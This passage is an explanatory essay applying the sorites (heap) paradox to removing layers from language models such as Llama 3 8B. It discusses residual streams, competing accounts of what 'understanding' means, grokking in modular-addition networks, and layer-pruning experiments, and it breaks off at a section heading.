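# The Sorites Problem for Neural Networks and Whether a Single Layer Can Understand

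## The heap argument and the layers of a network

In the sorites problem for neural networks, an engineer removes layers one at a time from a trained network that supposedly understands something. At the end nothing remains that understands, yet no single removal seems to have made the difference. The puzzle is based on an ancient Greek argument about heaps of grain. It has some practical relevance because engineers do remove layers from trained language models, a practice called layer pruning, to save memory and computing time. A related puzzle is whether one layer alone could understand anything.

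*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of three language models. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, passes text through 32 layers in sequence before it produces the next piece of a word. That is a common number of layers. Of the sixteen language models that Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein measured in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), Mistral-7B and two of the Qwen3.5 models also have 32. Suppose that the full Llama model understands simple English sentences. How many layers can we remove before it no longer does? Could one layer understand anything by itself?

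Whether a single layer can understand may well depend on the sense of "understand", but the argument has the same form in every sense. Someone who doubts that a language model understands anything can replace "understands" with "summarises a news story competently" and will face the same difficulty.

### The argument, one conditional at a time

Historians usually credit the heap argument to Eubulides of Miletus, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius lists *The Sorites* and *The Bald Head* among Eubulides' arguments (text hosted by the Perseus Digital Library). The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, Greek for heap. Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, presents the argument by subtraction. If a pile of salt is large enough to be a heap, removing one grain cannot make a relevant difference, and neither can removing the next. After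 enough removals, the argument concludes that a pinch of salt is a heap.

Llama 3 8B supplies a row of 33 cases. Let $a_1$ be the full model, $a_2$ the model minus one layer, and so on down to $a_{33}$, which has no layers at all. Let $F$ stand for "understands simple English sentences". Then:

- $Fa_1$
- If $Fa_1$, then $Fa_2$
- If $Fa_2$, then $Fa_3$
- and so on, down to: if $Fa_{32}$, then $Fa_{33}$
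- Therefore $Fa_{33}$

The argument's only rule of inference is modus ponens (from "P" and "if P then Q", infer "Q"), which it uses 32 times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions that an argument must meet to be an instance of the paradox. It must involve a finite series of cases, ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, if discernibly at all. The word must be true of the first case and false of the last. A series that meets these conditions is called a sorites series.

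The network meets these conditions less neatly than the salt does. The number of layers left does not determine which network remains, since there are about 601 million ways to keep sixteen layers out of 32, and some of the resulting subnetworks (networks made from some of a larger network's layers) will be much better than others. So the engineer has to choose an order of removal, and a different order gives a different series. The steps are also larger. By the published dimensions, one layer of Llama 3 8B holds about 218 million adjustable numbers and makes up a thirty-second of the stack, whereas one grain is a millionth of a million-grain heap. If that step seems too large, the engineer can instead remove the model's 1,024 attention heads (components within a layer) one at a time, which makes the argument longer but does not change its form.

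The individual premises are attractive because of tolerance, the assumption that a step this small never changes whether the word applies. The term is Wright's, and he gives reasons for the assumption that go beyond a failure to notice the boundary. "Heap" is a word for rough judgement, and nobody told to pour out a heap of sand expects to have to count the grains. The reason is different for "child". People attach rights, duties and explanations to the difference between a child and an adolescent, and the difference between one heartbeat and the next is too small to justify them.

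"Understands" resembles "child". A teacher says that a pupil understands fractions to explain why she gets new problems right, and trusts her with the next chapter because she understands them. If a 20-layer model answers almost exactly as the 21-layer model does, it would be odd to trust one and not the other, and odder still to explain the small difference in their answers by a complete loss of understanding. This reasoning requires the answers to be almost the same. If removing a layer wrecked the model, it would be false that the 20-layer model understands if the 21-layer model does, and there would be no paradox.

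Wright also describes a rival picture, in which two neighbouring states have agreed to have a border but not where it runs. It does not follow that a single pace can never take a traveller from one country into the other. Similarly, on this picture, no one can say which layer made the difference, but it does not follow that no layer did. Wright thinks the picture misdescribes words like "heap" and "child", if the reasons just given really do shape their meaning. But it shows that tolerance is a substantial claim, not just an admission of ignorance.

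Nobody can accept the conclusion, because a model with all 32 layers removed does not understand simple English sentences by any definition of understanding. Only two tables remain. One turns a token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and the other turns that list into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed this "zero-layer transformer". The model cannot move information between tokens, so it can predict the next token only from the present one, and at best it reproduces how often one token follows another. It can put "Obama" after "Barack", but it must respond identically to "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in Peru?" because both end in the same question mark.

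The argument also works in reverse. The zero-layer model does not understand, and adding one layer to a model that does not understand cannot make it understand, so the full model does not understand either. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox notes that even in antiquity people recognised that these arguments come in pairs, one by addition and one by subtraction. The same steps would prove that no quantity of grain is a heap, so sceptics about language models should not rely on the reverse version, though they may prefer it.

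Rejecting the conclusion has a difficult consequence, however. The 32 conditionals can be combined into one general premise, that if a model in the series understands, so does the next one down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the logician George Boolos's observation that a premise of this kind is absurd quite apart from the paradox. "If a person is a child on one day, then also on the next" entails that anyone who is a child at one day old is still a child at 36,500 days. Similarly, the network premise entails that if the full model understands, so does the one with no layers. The general premise therefore looks false. But in classical logic, if it is false, then some model in the series understands while the next one down, with one layer fewer, does not. Philosophers have proposed many ways to avoid that consequence or accept it.

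The middle of the series contains borderline cases, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science characterises them as doubtful cases that give rise to competing verdicts. Some are borderline only relative to a method. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, for example, but a calculation from his height and weight may settle it. In an absolute borderline case, no possible inquiry would settle the question. This distinction is useful for networks because a laboratory can run all 33 models and measure what each one does. Until someone does, the 18-layer model may be doubtful only for lack of evidence. If people had the complete results and still disagreed about whether it "understands", the doubt would come from the word, and further testing would not remove it.

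In the version of the problem that philosophers call the forced march, an evaluator must give a verdict on each model in turn. She must say yes to the first, and each yes seems to commit her to the next, but at some point she has to stop. She can stop by calling a stretch of the series borderline, but she must then say where that stretch begins, and that may be unclear too.

### What a layer adds, and why the rest runs without it

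Whether the steps are small depends on how the network works. Llama 3 8B is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. The tokens averaged 3.94 characters each in a sample of English, and an embedding table turns each one into a list of 4,096 numbers. This list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets the layers pass results to one another.

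A layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. For a given token, a head scores that token and the ones before it for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a head might bring information about the trophy to the position of "it". The layer then applies a feed-forward step to each token separately. This step expands the token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096.

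The layer then adds both results to what came in. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two additions separately, but together they come to

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of attention (no relation to the cases $a_1$ to $a_{33}$ above) and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward step. The feed-forward step operates on the stream after attention has made its addition, so $m_l$ depends on $a_l$. Substituting the formula into itself, as Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, do for residual networks generally, gives the state after all 32 layers:

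$$h_{32} = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{31} (a_l + m_l)$$

After the last layer, the list of numbers at each token is the token's embedding plus everything the layers have added. The output table then converts the list at the last token into a score for each possible next token.

To skip layer $s$, an engineer drops its two terms and sets $h_{s+1} = h_s$. Csordás and colleagues do this in Llama models, and *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same operation to models of protein sequences. The later layers can still run. Suppose the stream is (2, 0, 1) before layer 5, and layer 5 normally adds (0, 1, 0), so that layer 6 receives (2, 1, 1). Without layer 5, layer 6 receives (2, 0, 1). It can still use this input, which has three numbers as before, two of them unchanged. But its output will be slightly different, and so will the output of every layer after it. Deleting a layer therefore removes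 that layer's terms from the sum and also changes the later ones.

Lists of matching length let the program run after a layer is deleted, but they don't ensure that it runs well. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two image classifiers. One used an older design, VGG, in which each layer's output replaces its input, so that three layers compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. They gave all its layers the same width so that any one could be deleted. Deleting any single layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The other was a residual network of 110 layers in 54 blocks, which adds each block's output to its input, as a transformer does. Deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect at the few blocks that shrink the image.

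They explain this by counting paths. Information can go through a block or around it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. After ten deletions, $2^{44}$ paths remained, and the network misclassified roughly a fifth of the images. The VGG network has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. These numbers come from small image classifiers from a decade ago and do not transfer to Llama, but the difference between layers that replace their input and layers that add to it does.

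The network version of the heap argument therefore depends partly on the network's architecture. The first conditional is plainly false for a VGG network, so there is no paradox, but it is at least plausible for a residual network. *QTALE* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that if a layer barely changes the residual stream, removing it has little effect on the final prediction.

That reasoning is easy to overextend, because a small change in the stream may still be a large change in what the model can do, and tolerance for "understands" requires the change in ability to be small. Gahtan and colleagues calculate an "effective depth", a number that falls towards 1 as the states of the stream at different layers become more alike. If every layer's addition were unrelated to the others, a 32-layer model would still score only 64/33, or about 1.9, because each state contains all the earlier additions.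 Fifteen of their sixteen models scored below this kind of reference value. The researchers attribute this largely to correlation between the layers' additions and do not take it as evidence that the models leave their depth unused.

Some newer designs complicate the counting. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, call the additive formula the backbone of modern language models, but they also describe recent models that carry several residual streams in parallel. Each layer mixes these streams to form its input and writes its output back to them. The looped models that Ouyang and colleagues study run the same stored layers repeatedly. A model with two opening layers, four middle layers that it runs six times, and two closing layers stores eight layers and executes 28. Deleting one of the middle four removes six steps of computation, so removing one layer is a larger step there than in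 Llama 3 8B.

### Bricks and houses

Two questions about a network are easy to confuse. The series question is how far along the row of shrinking networks the word "understands" still applies. The part question is whether a single layer, either alone or at work inside the whole network, understands anything. The corresponding questions about a house are how many bricks it needs and whether one brick is a small house, and these are easier to tell apart.

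Suppose a court rules that a house needs at least 5,000 bricks. That settles when a house being demolished brick by brick stops being a house, and it means the last brick is not one. It does not mean that nothing made in one piece can be a house, since people have lived in rooms cut from a single rock. Similarly, suppose Llama 3 8B needed at least twelve layers to understand. Then the one layer left at the end of the series, between the embedding table and the output table, would not understand. But that layer was trained alongside 31 others. The series never includes a network that had a depth of one from the start (depth is the number of layers in sequence) and an enormous width (the amount of computation side by side within a layer). It also never includes a layer in its normal place in the running model, because the series removes the layers around it.

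Deciding whether a single layer understands does not settle how many layers understanding requires. A brick is not a small house, since it has no rooms or roof, but this does not show how many bricks a house needs. Similarly, someone who is certain that no single layer understands has as yet no reason to draw the line at three layers rather than twenty, or to expect a sharp line at all. The problem remains even if part of a network can understand a little. *Bigram Subnetworks* reports that less than 0.2% of a language model's parameters, concentrated in the feed-forward step of the first layer, can suffice for basic next-token prediction. If one called that a very small piece of understanding, it would still be unclear when the shrinking Llama stops understanding sentences.

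The confusion matters most when someone argues that the full network cannot understand because none of its layers does. The backward heap argument reaches the same conclusion, but it relies on tolerance, the claim that one more layer never makes the difference. The argument from the layers relies on a different principle, that a whole has no ability which all its parts lack. This principle is false in general, since a house keeps out the rain although no brick in it does. The sceptic would have to show separately that it holds for understanding, and solving the heap paradox would not show this.

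## Deciding what "understand" means and how to test for it

Suppose the 20-layer version of Llama 3 8B still answers "Is Paris in France?" correctly. For one observer, that is enough to say the model understands the question. Another wants to know how the model got to "yes", since it might have used a shortcut. A third doubts that anything without experience understands words. All three accept the test result but disagree about what "understands" means, so they will place the cutoff for understanding at different points among the 33 models, or deny that there is one.

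### Four candidate properties

Reliable performance is the least demanding candidate. On this option, a system understands sentences of some kind if it responds to them correctly over a wide range of cases, including new ones. People judge each other this way, as when a teacher marks a pupil's answers to see whether the pupil understands fractions. Performance is also easy to measure, and it is usually what users care about. Interpretationism, associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is a related view about beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough, whatever its internal states are like. They leave open whether language models meet even this standard, because a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

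The case for defining understanding as the right internal organisation is that students can get the same marks in different ways. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* compares three students of arithmetic. One has memorised many sums, another knows the rule for carrying digits, and the third can also derive that rule from how place value works. If the exam includes only sums the memoriser knows, all three get full marks. But knowing that 7 + 5 = 12 doesn't help the memoriser with 8 + 5. Freeborn draws on the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who argued that understanding grows as fewer principles cover more facts. Defining understanding this way explains why good performance will extend to new cases, which a list of past successes cannot do.

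However, an orderly internal structure might have no effect on a system's performance, so a stricter test can require rule-like knowledge that causes the performance. Behaviour alone rarely shows which rule a system follows. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may give the same answers whether it uses the shape of the ears or the shape of the pupils, so we can tell which it uses only by examining the internal causes of its answers.

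The last candidate is conscious grasp of meaning. Its best-known advocate is John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment describes a man who answers Chinese questions by following rules for symbols he cannot read. A person who hears a sentence in her own language, and then one in a language she has never learned, notices a difference that seems to have little to do with what she says next. This option also explains why few people would say that a pocket calculator understands addition, even though it never gets a simple sum wrong and circuits that embody the rules of addition cause its answers. But nobody has an agreed test for conscious grasp in a machine.

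### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes in detail what the right organisation might be. It treats understanding as seeing connections, and distinguishes three tiers by what the model connects and which mechanism makes the connection.

Conceptual understanding depends on features. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for an input) that responds to one thing under many descriptions. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the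 model writes, not only that it correlates with mentions of the bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding adds links between features to reflect how things happen to be. Feed-forward steps store many of these links in their weights, so an active "Golden Gate Bridge" feature can switch on "in San Francisco". Some models also track a changing situation. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT on only lists of moves from the board game Othello, and they could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When they altered the internal record of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

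Principled understanding requires a circuit, meaning a group of attention heads and feed-forward units that together compute the answers to a class of questions, so the model no longer has to store each answer separately.

A model can operate at several tiers at once, though. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from verbatim recall to general circuits, with little central control. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism puts the total near 92 while others work out its last digits, and together they produce 95. The better mechanism does not always determine the output. Researchers found a circuit that tracks the logical form of simple arguments, but mechanisms that respond to plausibility can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as one whose conclusion is that some apples are institutions.

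Performance alone can be a poor guide to what a shrinking network has lost. If deleting a layer destroys the circuit for a task but leaves a shortcut that gives the same answers, performance holds steady while organisation gets worse. A network can also lose one ability and keep another. Beckmann and Queloz report an experiment in which removing one class of weight components suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning. A network halfway through a series of deletions may therefore have lost most of its organisation for one task and little for another.

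### Tacit knowledge of rules

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues for rule-like knowledge using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge, such as that of a database containing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and mere conformity, where a system's behaviour fits a rule and nothing more. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't state the rule anywhere but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour.

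Davies sets three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, as words do. Causal systematicity requires a common internal cause wherever the answers share a pattern. For example, a single component should contribute to every completion that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Syntactic structure requires those sentences to share some property inside the network that activates this component.

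Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the condition on syntactic structure. The internal pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no shared property to trigger a common cause. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Transformers place inputs with similar meanings close together in embedding space, and closeness is enough if it leads to the same processing.

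Her main evidence that it does is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model. For example, they could make it answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if all the sentences about the tower depend on a single component. If the network had memorised each sentence separately, an edit would change only one sentence.

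Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or affected other facts, and a later study found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where the network stores a fact. She also sets aside the dispute over whether tacit knowledge should be called knowledge. To conclude that GPT-J understood anything, one must also assume that tacit knowledge of enough rules amounts to understanding. Her weaker condition also matters for the heap problem, because it can allow borderline cases of tacit knowledge that Davies's original would have excluded. It depends on how close two inputs are, which is a matter of degree, rather than on whether they share a property.

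### A network that learns to add on a clock

We can illustrate all these options with one small network, because researchers know almost exactly what it computes. The network does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues started this line of research at OpenAI with *Grokking* (2022). They trained two-layer transformers on operations such as addition and division modulo 97, using only part of each operation's table. In their best-known run, on division, the network was nearly perfect on the training examples within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. They called this late jump in accuracy grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

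A year later Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They used 30% of the sums, about 3,830, for training and the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. They also applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions.

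The network soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), the test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. By then the network was representing numbers as rotations. On the simplest version of the circle, each unit is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding 55 and 71 means turning 175.2 degrees and then another 226.2, for a total of 401.4 degrees. Because a full turn returns to the start, this is the same position as 41.4 degrees, which represents 13, the correct answer.

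The network turns a number $n$ into the angle $2\pi kn/113$, where $k$ is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. If $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$, it combines them by the school formula

$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

and its partner for the sine. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of approximately

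$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the $\alpha_k$ are weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single slow circle would be imprecise, since with $k = 1$ the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 against 1 for 13. The network uses five faster ones, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the fastest, 14 scores −0.97. If the five counted equally, 13 would score 5 in total and 14 about −2.

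Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of what the network computes and measuring its loss, a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The loss fell by 70% when they kept only the parts of the output that belong to the five frequencies. It rose to 5.27 when they instead removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the feed-forward step affects the output. That is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

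Repeating the same deletions throughout training shows that the sudden jump in accuracy followed a long, gradual change inside the network. Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorised the training sums, and removing the five frequencies hardly hurt its answers to them. As the circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, those answers came to depend more and more on the five frequencies, although test performance hardly changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the network only then began to get unseen sums right.

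| Does the network understand addition modulo 113? | Epoch 1,400: training sums memorised | Epoch 9,400: circuit formed, unseen sums still mostly wrong | Epoch 14,000: memorised answers cleared out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | No, unless the test repeats training sums | No | Yes |
| Right organisation | No | Largely | Yes |
| Rule-like knowledge that causes the answers | No | In part | Yes |
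| Conscious grasp | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The options differ most in the middle column. At epoch 9,400 the circuit exists and already helps produce the answers to the training sums, but what remains of the memorised solution still spoils the answers to sums outside the training set.

Even the last column is open to dispute. Beckmann and Queloz count the finished circuit as principled understanding because one true principle replaces thousands of separate facts and extends to new cases. But the network cannot be tested on any other modulus, because its input is only two numbers and an equals sign. A pupil who could add modulo 113 but had no idea how to add modulo 114 would resemble Freeborn's student who can carry digits but cannot say why carrying works.

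Later research has complicated the picture without overturning it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never made the switch without weight decay or some similar pressure, though the best-known run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same late jump in much simpler statistical methods, including linear regression, so the jump alone is poor evidence of understanding. Networks can also learn different circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how different training settings produced a circuit nicknamed "pizza" instead of the original "clock". *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports a claim by McCracken and colleagues that transformers and plain feed-forward networks share a single, more abstract algorithm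 for the task. Anyone who makes understanding depend on the right organisation therefore has to say how closely the organisation must match, because if only the clock circuit counts, a pizza network that gets every sum right does not understand.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained feed-forward networks on addition modulo 97 after giving some of the training sums wrong answers. With 30% wrong, the trained network got 0.40% of unseen sums right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced the wave in each neuron's weights with a perfect wave of the same main frequency and timing, and the rebuilt network got 95.8% right. Much of the algorithm was evidently already present in the original network. That network therefore understood something about addition on a lenient version of the organisation option, but nothing on the performance option. It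 also lacked rule-like knowledge in Davies's sense, because the structure was not producing correct answers.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to the performance option comes from Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), which describes a hypothetical machine. A team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores the list. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would pass any conversational test of up to an hour, but Block judged it no more intelligent than a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. If that is right, intelligence and understanding cannot consist in performance.

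Anyone could build a version of the machine for modular addition. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 scores 100%. Testing the memorising network on sums outside its training set revealed that it had only memorised answers. The same test cannot reveal this about the table, which contains every sum, so we can distinguish the table from the circuit only by examining how they work inside.

A common reply is that Block's own machine could not exist. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly one line of text. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if only one string in a billion billion made sense, the lookup table would need more entries than there are atoms. Block could accept this, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample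 to a definition. But a real system that converses well on any subject cannot be doing it all by lookup, so its performance is good evidence of some better organisation. Someone who argues this way still uses performance as a test for understanding but no longer as the meaning of "understands".

Defenders of performance can instead amend the definition, for example by requiring the system to produce its answers with a reasonable amount of memory. This excludes the table, but how much memory a machine uses is a fact about its internal workings, so the amended definition is partly about organisation. Or they can accept that the table understands. An interpretationist who cares only about behaviour has some reason to accept this, though few people find it easy to believe.

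Another reply is that language models are nothing like Block's machine. Goldstein and Levinstein point to the modular addition network and to Othello-GPT, which played legal moves in a quarter of the game that researchers had withheld from its training data. This defends the models well, but much of it rests on evidence about their internals and on tests of new cases, so it does little to support the idea that any sufficiently good performance is enough for understanding. The defence also holds only task by task, because if Beckmann and Queloz are right about the mix of mechanisms, some of a model's answers do come from something like a table. A wide, shallow network that imitates a deep one's answers raises a milder form of the same worry.

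### How much is enough

Understanding clearly comes in degrees in many respects. Freeborn describes students with progressively deeper grasps of arithmetic. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the usual conditions for representing the world more fully than a robot vacuum cleaner does. They add that there may be no determinate fact about how fully a system must meet these conditions to count as representing the world.

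A graded measure can rank Swaroop's networks without settling which of them understand addition modulo 97. With no wrong answers in the training data, the finished network got 99.98% of unseen sums right. With 5% wrong it got 92.7%, with 10% wrong 55.2%, and with 15% wrong 20.7%. Anyone who accepts the performance option will accept this ranking. But it is unclear whether the network that scored 55.2% understands, because it does over fifty times better than guessing and is still wrong almost half the time. A more precise score would not settle the question, just as a man's exact height does not settle whether he is tall.

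Researchers can choose a pass mark. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) classifies a run as grokking if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%. Power and colleagues used 99% when they timed how long networks took to generalise. Both are sensible ways to count runs, but neither is based on evidence that a network at 94.9% differs in kind from one at 95.1%. A laboratory with another purpose could reasonably choose a different mark.

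For many purposes, reporting only scores would be better than saying that a model "understands". But people use the word to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release the 20-layer model. For those decisions, "scores well enough to release" is as open to the heap argument as "understands" is.

Understanding can also be judged on more than one scale. The complete lookup table has perfect accuracy but no general method, while Swaroop's worst network has most of a general method but almost no accuracy. We can't say which understands addition better without first deciding how to weigh accuracy against having a general method, so the meaning of "more understanding" can be as unsettled as that of "understanding".

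### Choosing a test and keeping to it

Someone who uses "understand" to mean reliable performance should give every network in the series the same questions, keep those questions out of the training data, vary their wording, and set the pass mark in advance. Testing a series of 33 models this way takes little more than computer time.

The organisation option requires examining the inside of each network. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from the activations, and can trace which components compute the answer. A circuit found in the full model may be missing from the 25-layer version even if both give the same answers, so analysing only the first network in the series is not enough. Repeating the analysis is laborious, as Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work for a single one-layer network and a single task.

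To test for rule-like knowledge, the experimenter alters the suspected common cause of the related answers and checks whether they all change while unrelated answers stay the same. A probe cannot replace this intervention, because it may detect information that the network never uses.

There is no comparable test for conscious understanding. A high score on a reading test doesn't show whether a network has it, because that judgment depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts. Philosophers also dispute whether consciousness allows borderline cases.

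The chosen option has to stay the same along the series. The heap argument moves from "if $Fa_1$, then $Fa_2$" to "if $Fa_2$, then $Fa_3$", and the steps connect only if $F$ means the same thing throughout. Suppose someone goes backwards through the training of the modular addition network. At epoch 14,000 she says it understands because it gets unseen sums right. At epoch 9,400 it no longer gets them right, but she says it understands because the circuit is still there. At epoch 1,400 the circuit is gone, but she says it understands because it still gets its training sums right. She ends up applying "understands" to a network that has only memorised because she changed the standard each time the network was about to fail it, not because she relied on tolerance.

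The opposite mistake is to change the standard for understanding partway through, which can create a cutoff where there may be none. A critic might grant that the full Llama understands simple sentences because it answers questions about them, then deny that a two-layer version does because nothing so simple could be conscious. If understanding requires consciousness, the full model may never have understood anything either. To apply the question-answering standard to both, the critic would have to test how well the two-layer version answers.

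## Removing and compressing layers, and what is lost

The heap argument needs a series of networks, which an engineer can build in several ways. Which abilities are lost first, and how suddenly, depends on the method.

### Four ways to shrink a network

The simplest method is to delete some layers and connect the rest. The remaining layers keep their weights, but those after a deleted layer now receive a kind of input that did not occur in training.

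Merging also makes the network shallower, but it combines the weights of several layers into one layer instead of discarding some of the layers. The merged layer may retain something of each original.

Quantization keeps every layer but lowers numerical precision by rounding the weights. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. The network still goes through the same steps in the same order, but less exactly.

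Engineers can also train a shallower network to imitate the original's answers, a method called distillation. They often start from a pruned version of the original. Distillation aims to preserve the original's behaviour but doesn't guarantee the same internal computation, so the shallower network may reach the same answers in a different way.

Taken far enough, each of these methods produces a behaviour-changing series, in which the last network can do less than the first. Philosophers of mind more often discuss a behaviour-preserving series, in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. The inputs, the outputs and the internal pattern of causes stay the same throughout. If understanding is reliable performance, the right organisation, or rule-like knowledge that causes the answers, the person still understands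 after every replacement. The person could stop understanding only if understanding requires something more, such as consciousness. Researchers can measure when a network loses abilities as layers are deleted, but those measurements are not evidence about what happens when chips replace neurons.

An engineer could create a series of systems that behave exactly alike by moving a language model's layers, one at a time, onto another make of chip that does the same arithmetic. Mildly rounding the model's numbers nearly preserves its behaviour, but changes some answers.

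### The size of a step and the order of the steps

Removing one layer from Llama 3 8B deletes about 218 million weights, or 2.7% of the model's 8 billion. Attention in each layer uses two tables of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and two of 4,096 × 1,024, about 42 million weights. The feed-forward step uses three tables of 4,096 × 14,336, about 176 million. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions, reduced the memory it occupied from 14.96 to 11.71 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight and 1,024³ bytes per gigabyte, that is also 218 million weights per layer.

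Removing one layer can do more damage than removing another, even though all 32 steps are equal by this measure. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed single layers near the middle of Llama3-8B and ran each resulting model on seven multiple-choice tests. The average score was 68.7% without layer 17 (counting from zero) and 75.9% without layer 19. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described scene, the scores were 47.4% and 71.9%. On three of the seven tests, however, removing layer 17 was no worse than removing layer 19.

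The effect of deleting a layer also depends on which layers are already missing. Shi and colleagues deleted four layers individually, and the average fell least without layer 19. But when layer 18 is already missing, deleting layer 19 lowers the average from 73.7% to 66.6%. So an engineer can't establish that each deletion in a series has a small effect by testing each layer separately on the full network.

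Shrestha and colleagues compared three orders of removal: deleting layers from the end backwards, starting with the layers that change the residual stream least, and searching at each step for the layer whose removal hurt test performance least. They then trained each pruned network to recover. After losing two layers, the Llama model pruned by least change kept 97.7% of its original score for summarising news. The one pruned from the end kept 3.7% of that score, but 87.1% of its score on school mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, deleting from the end was the best of the three orders when two layers were removed and the worst when seven were.

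It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "the 30-layer version" of a 32-layer model can summarise, because the answer depends on which two layers are removed. Of the 496 possible pairs, removing at least one nearly destroys the ability, while removing another leaves it almost intact.

### How multiple-choice answers collapse

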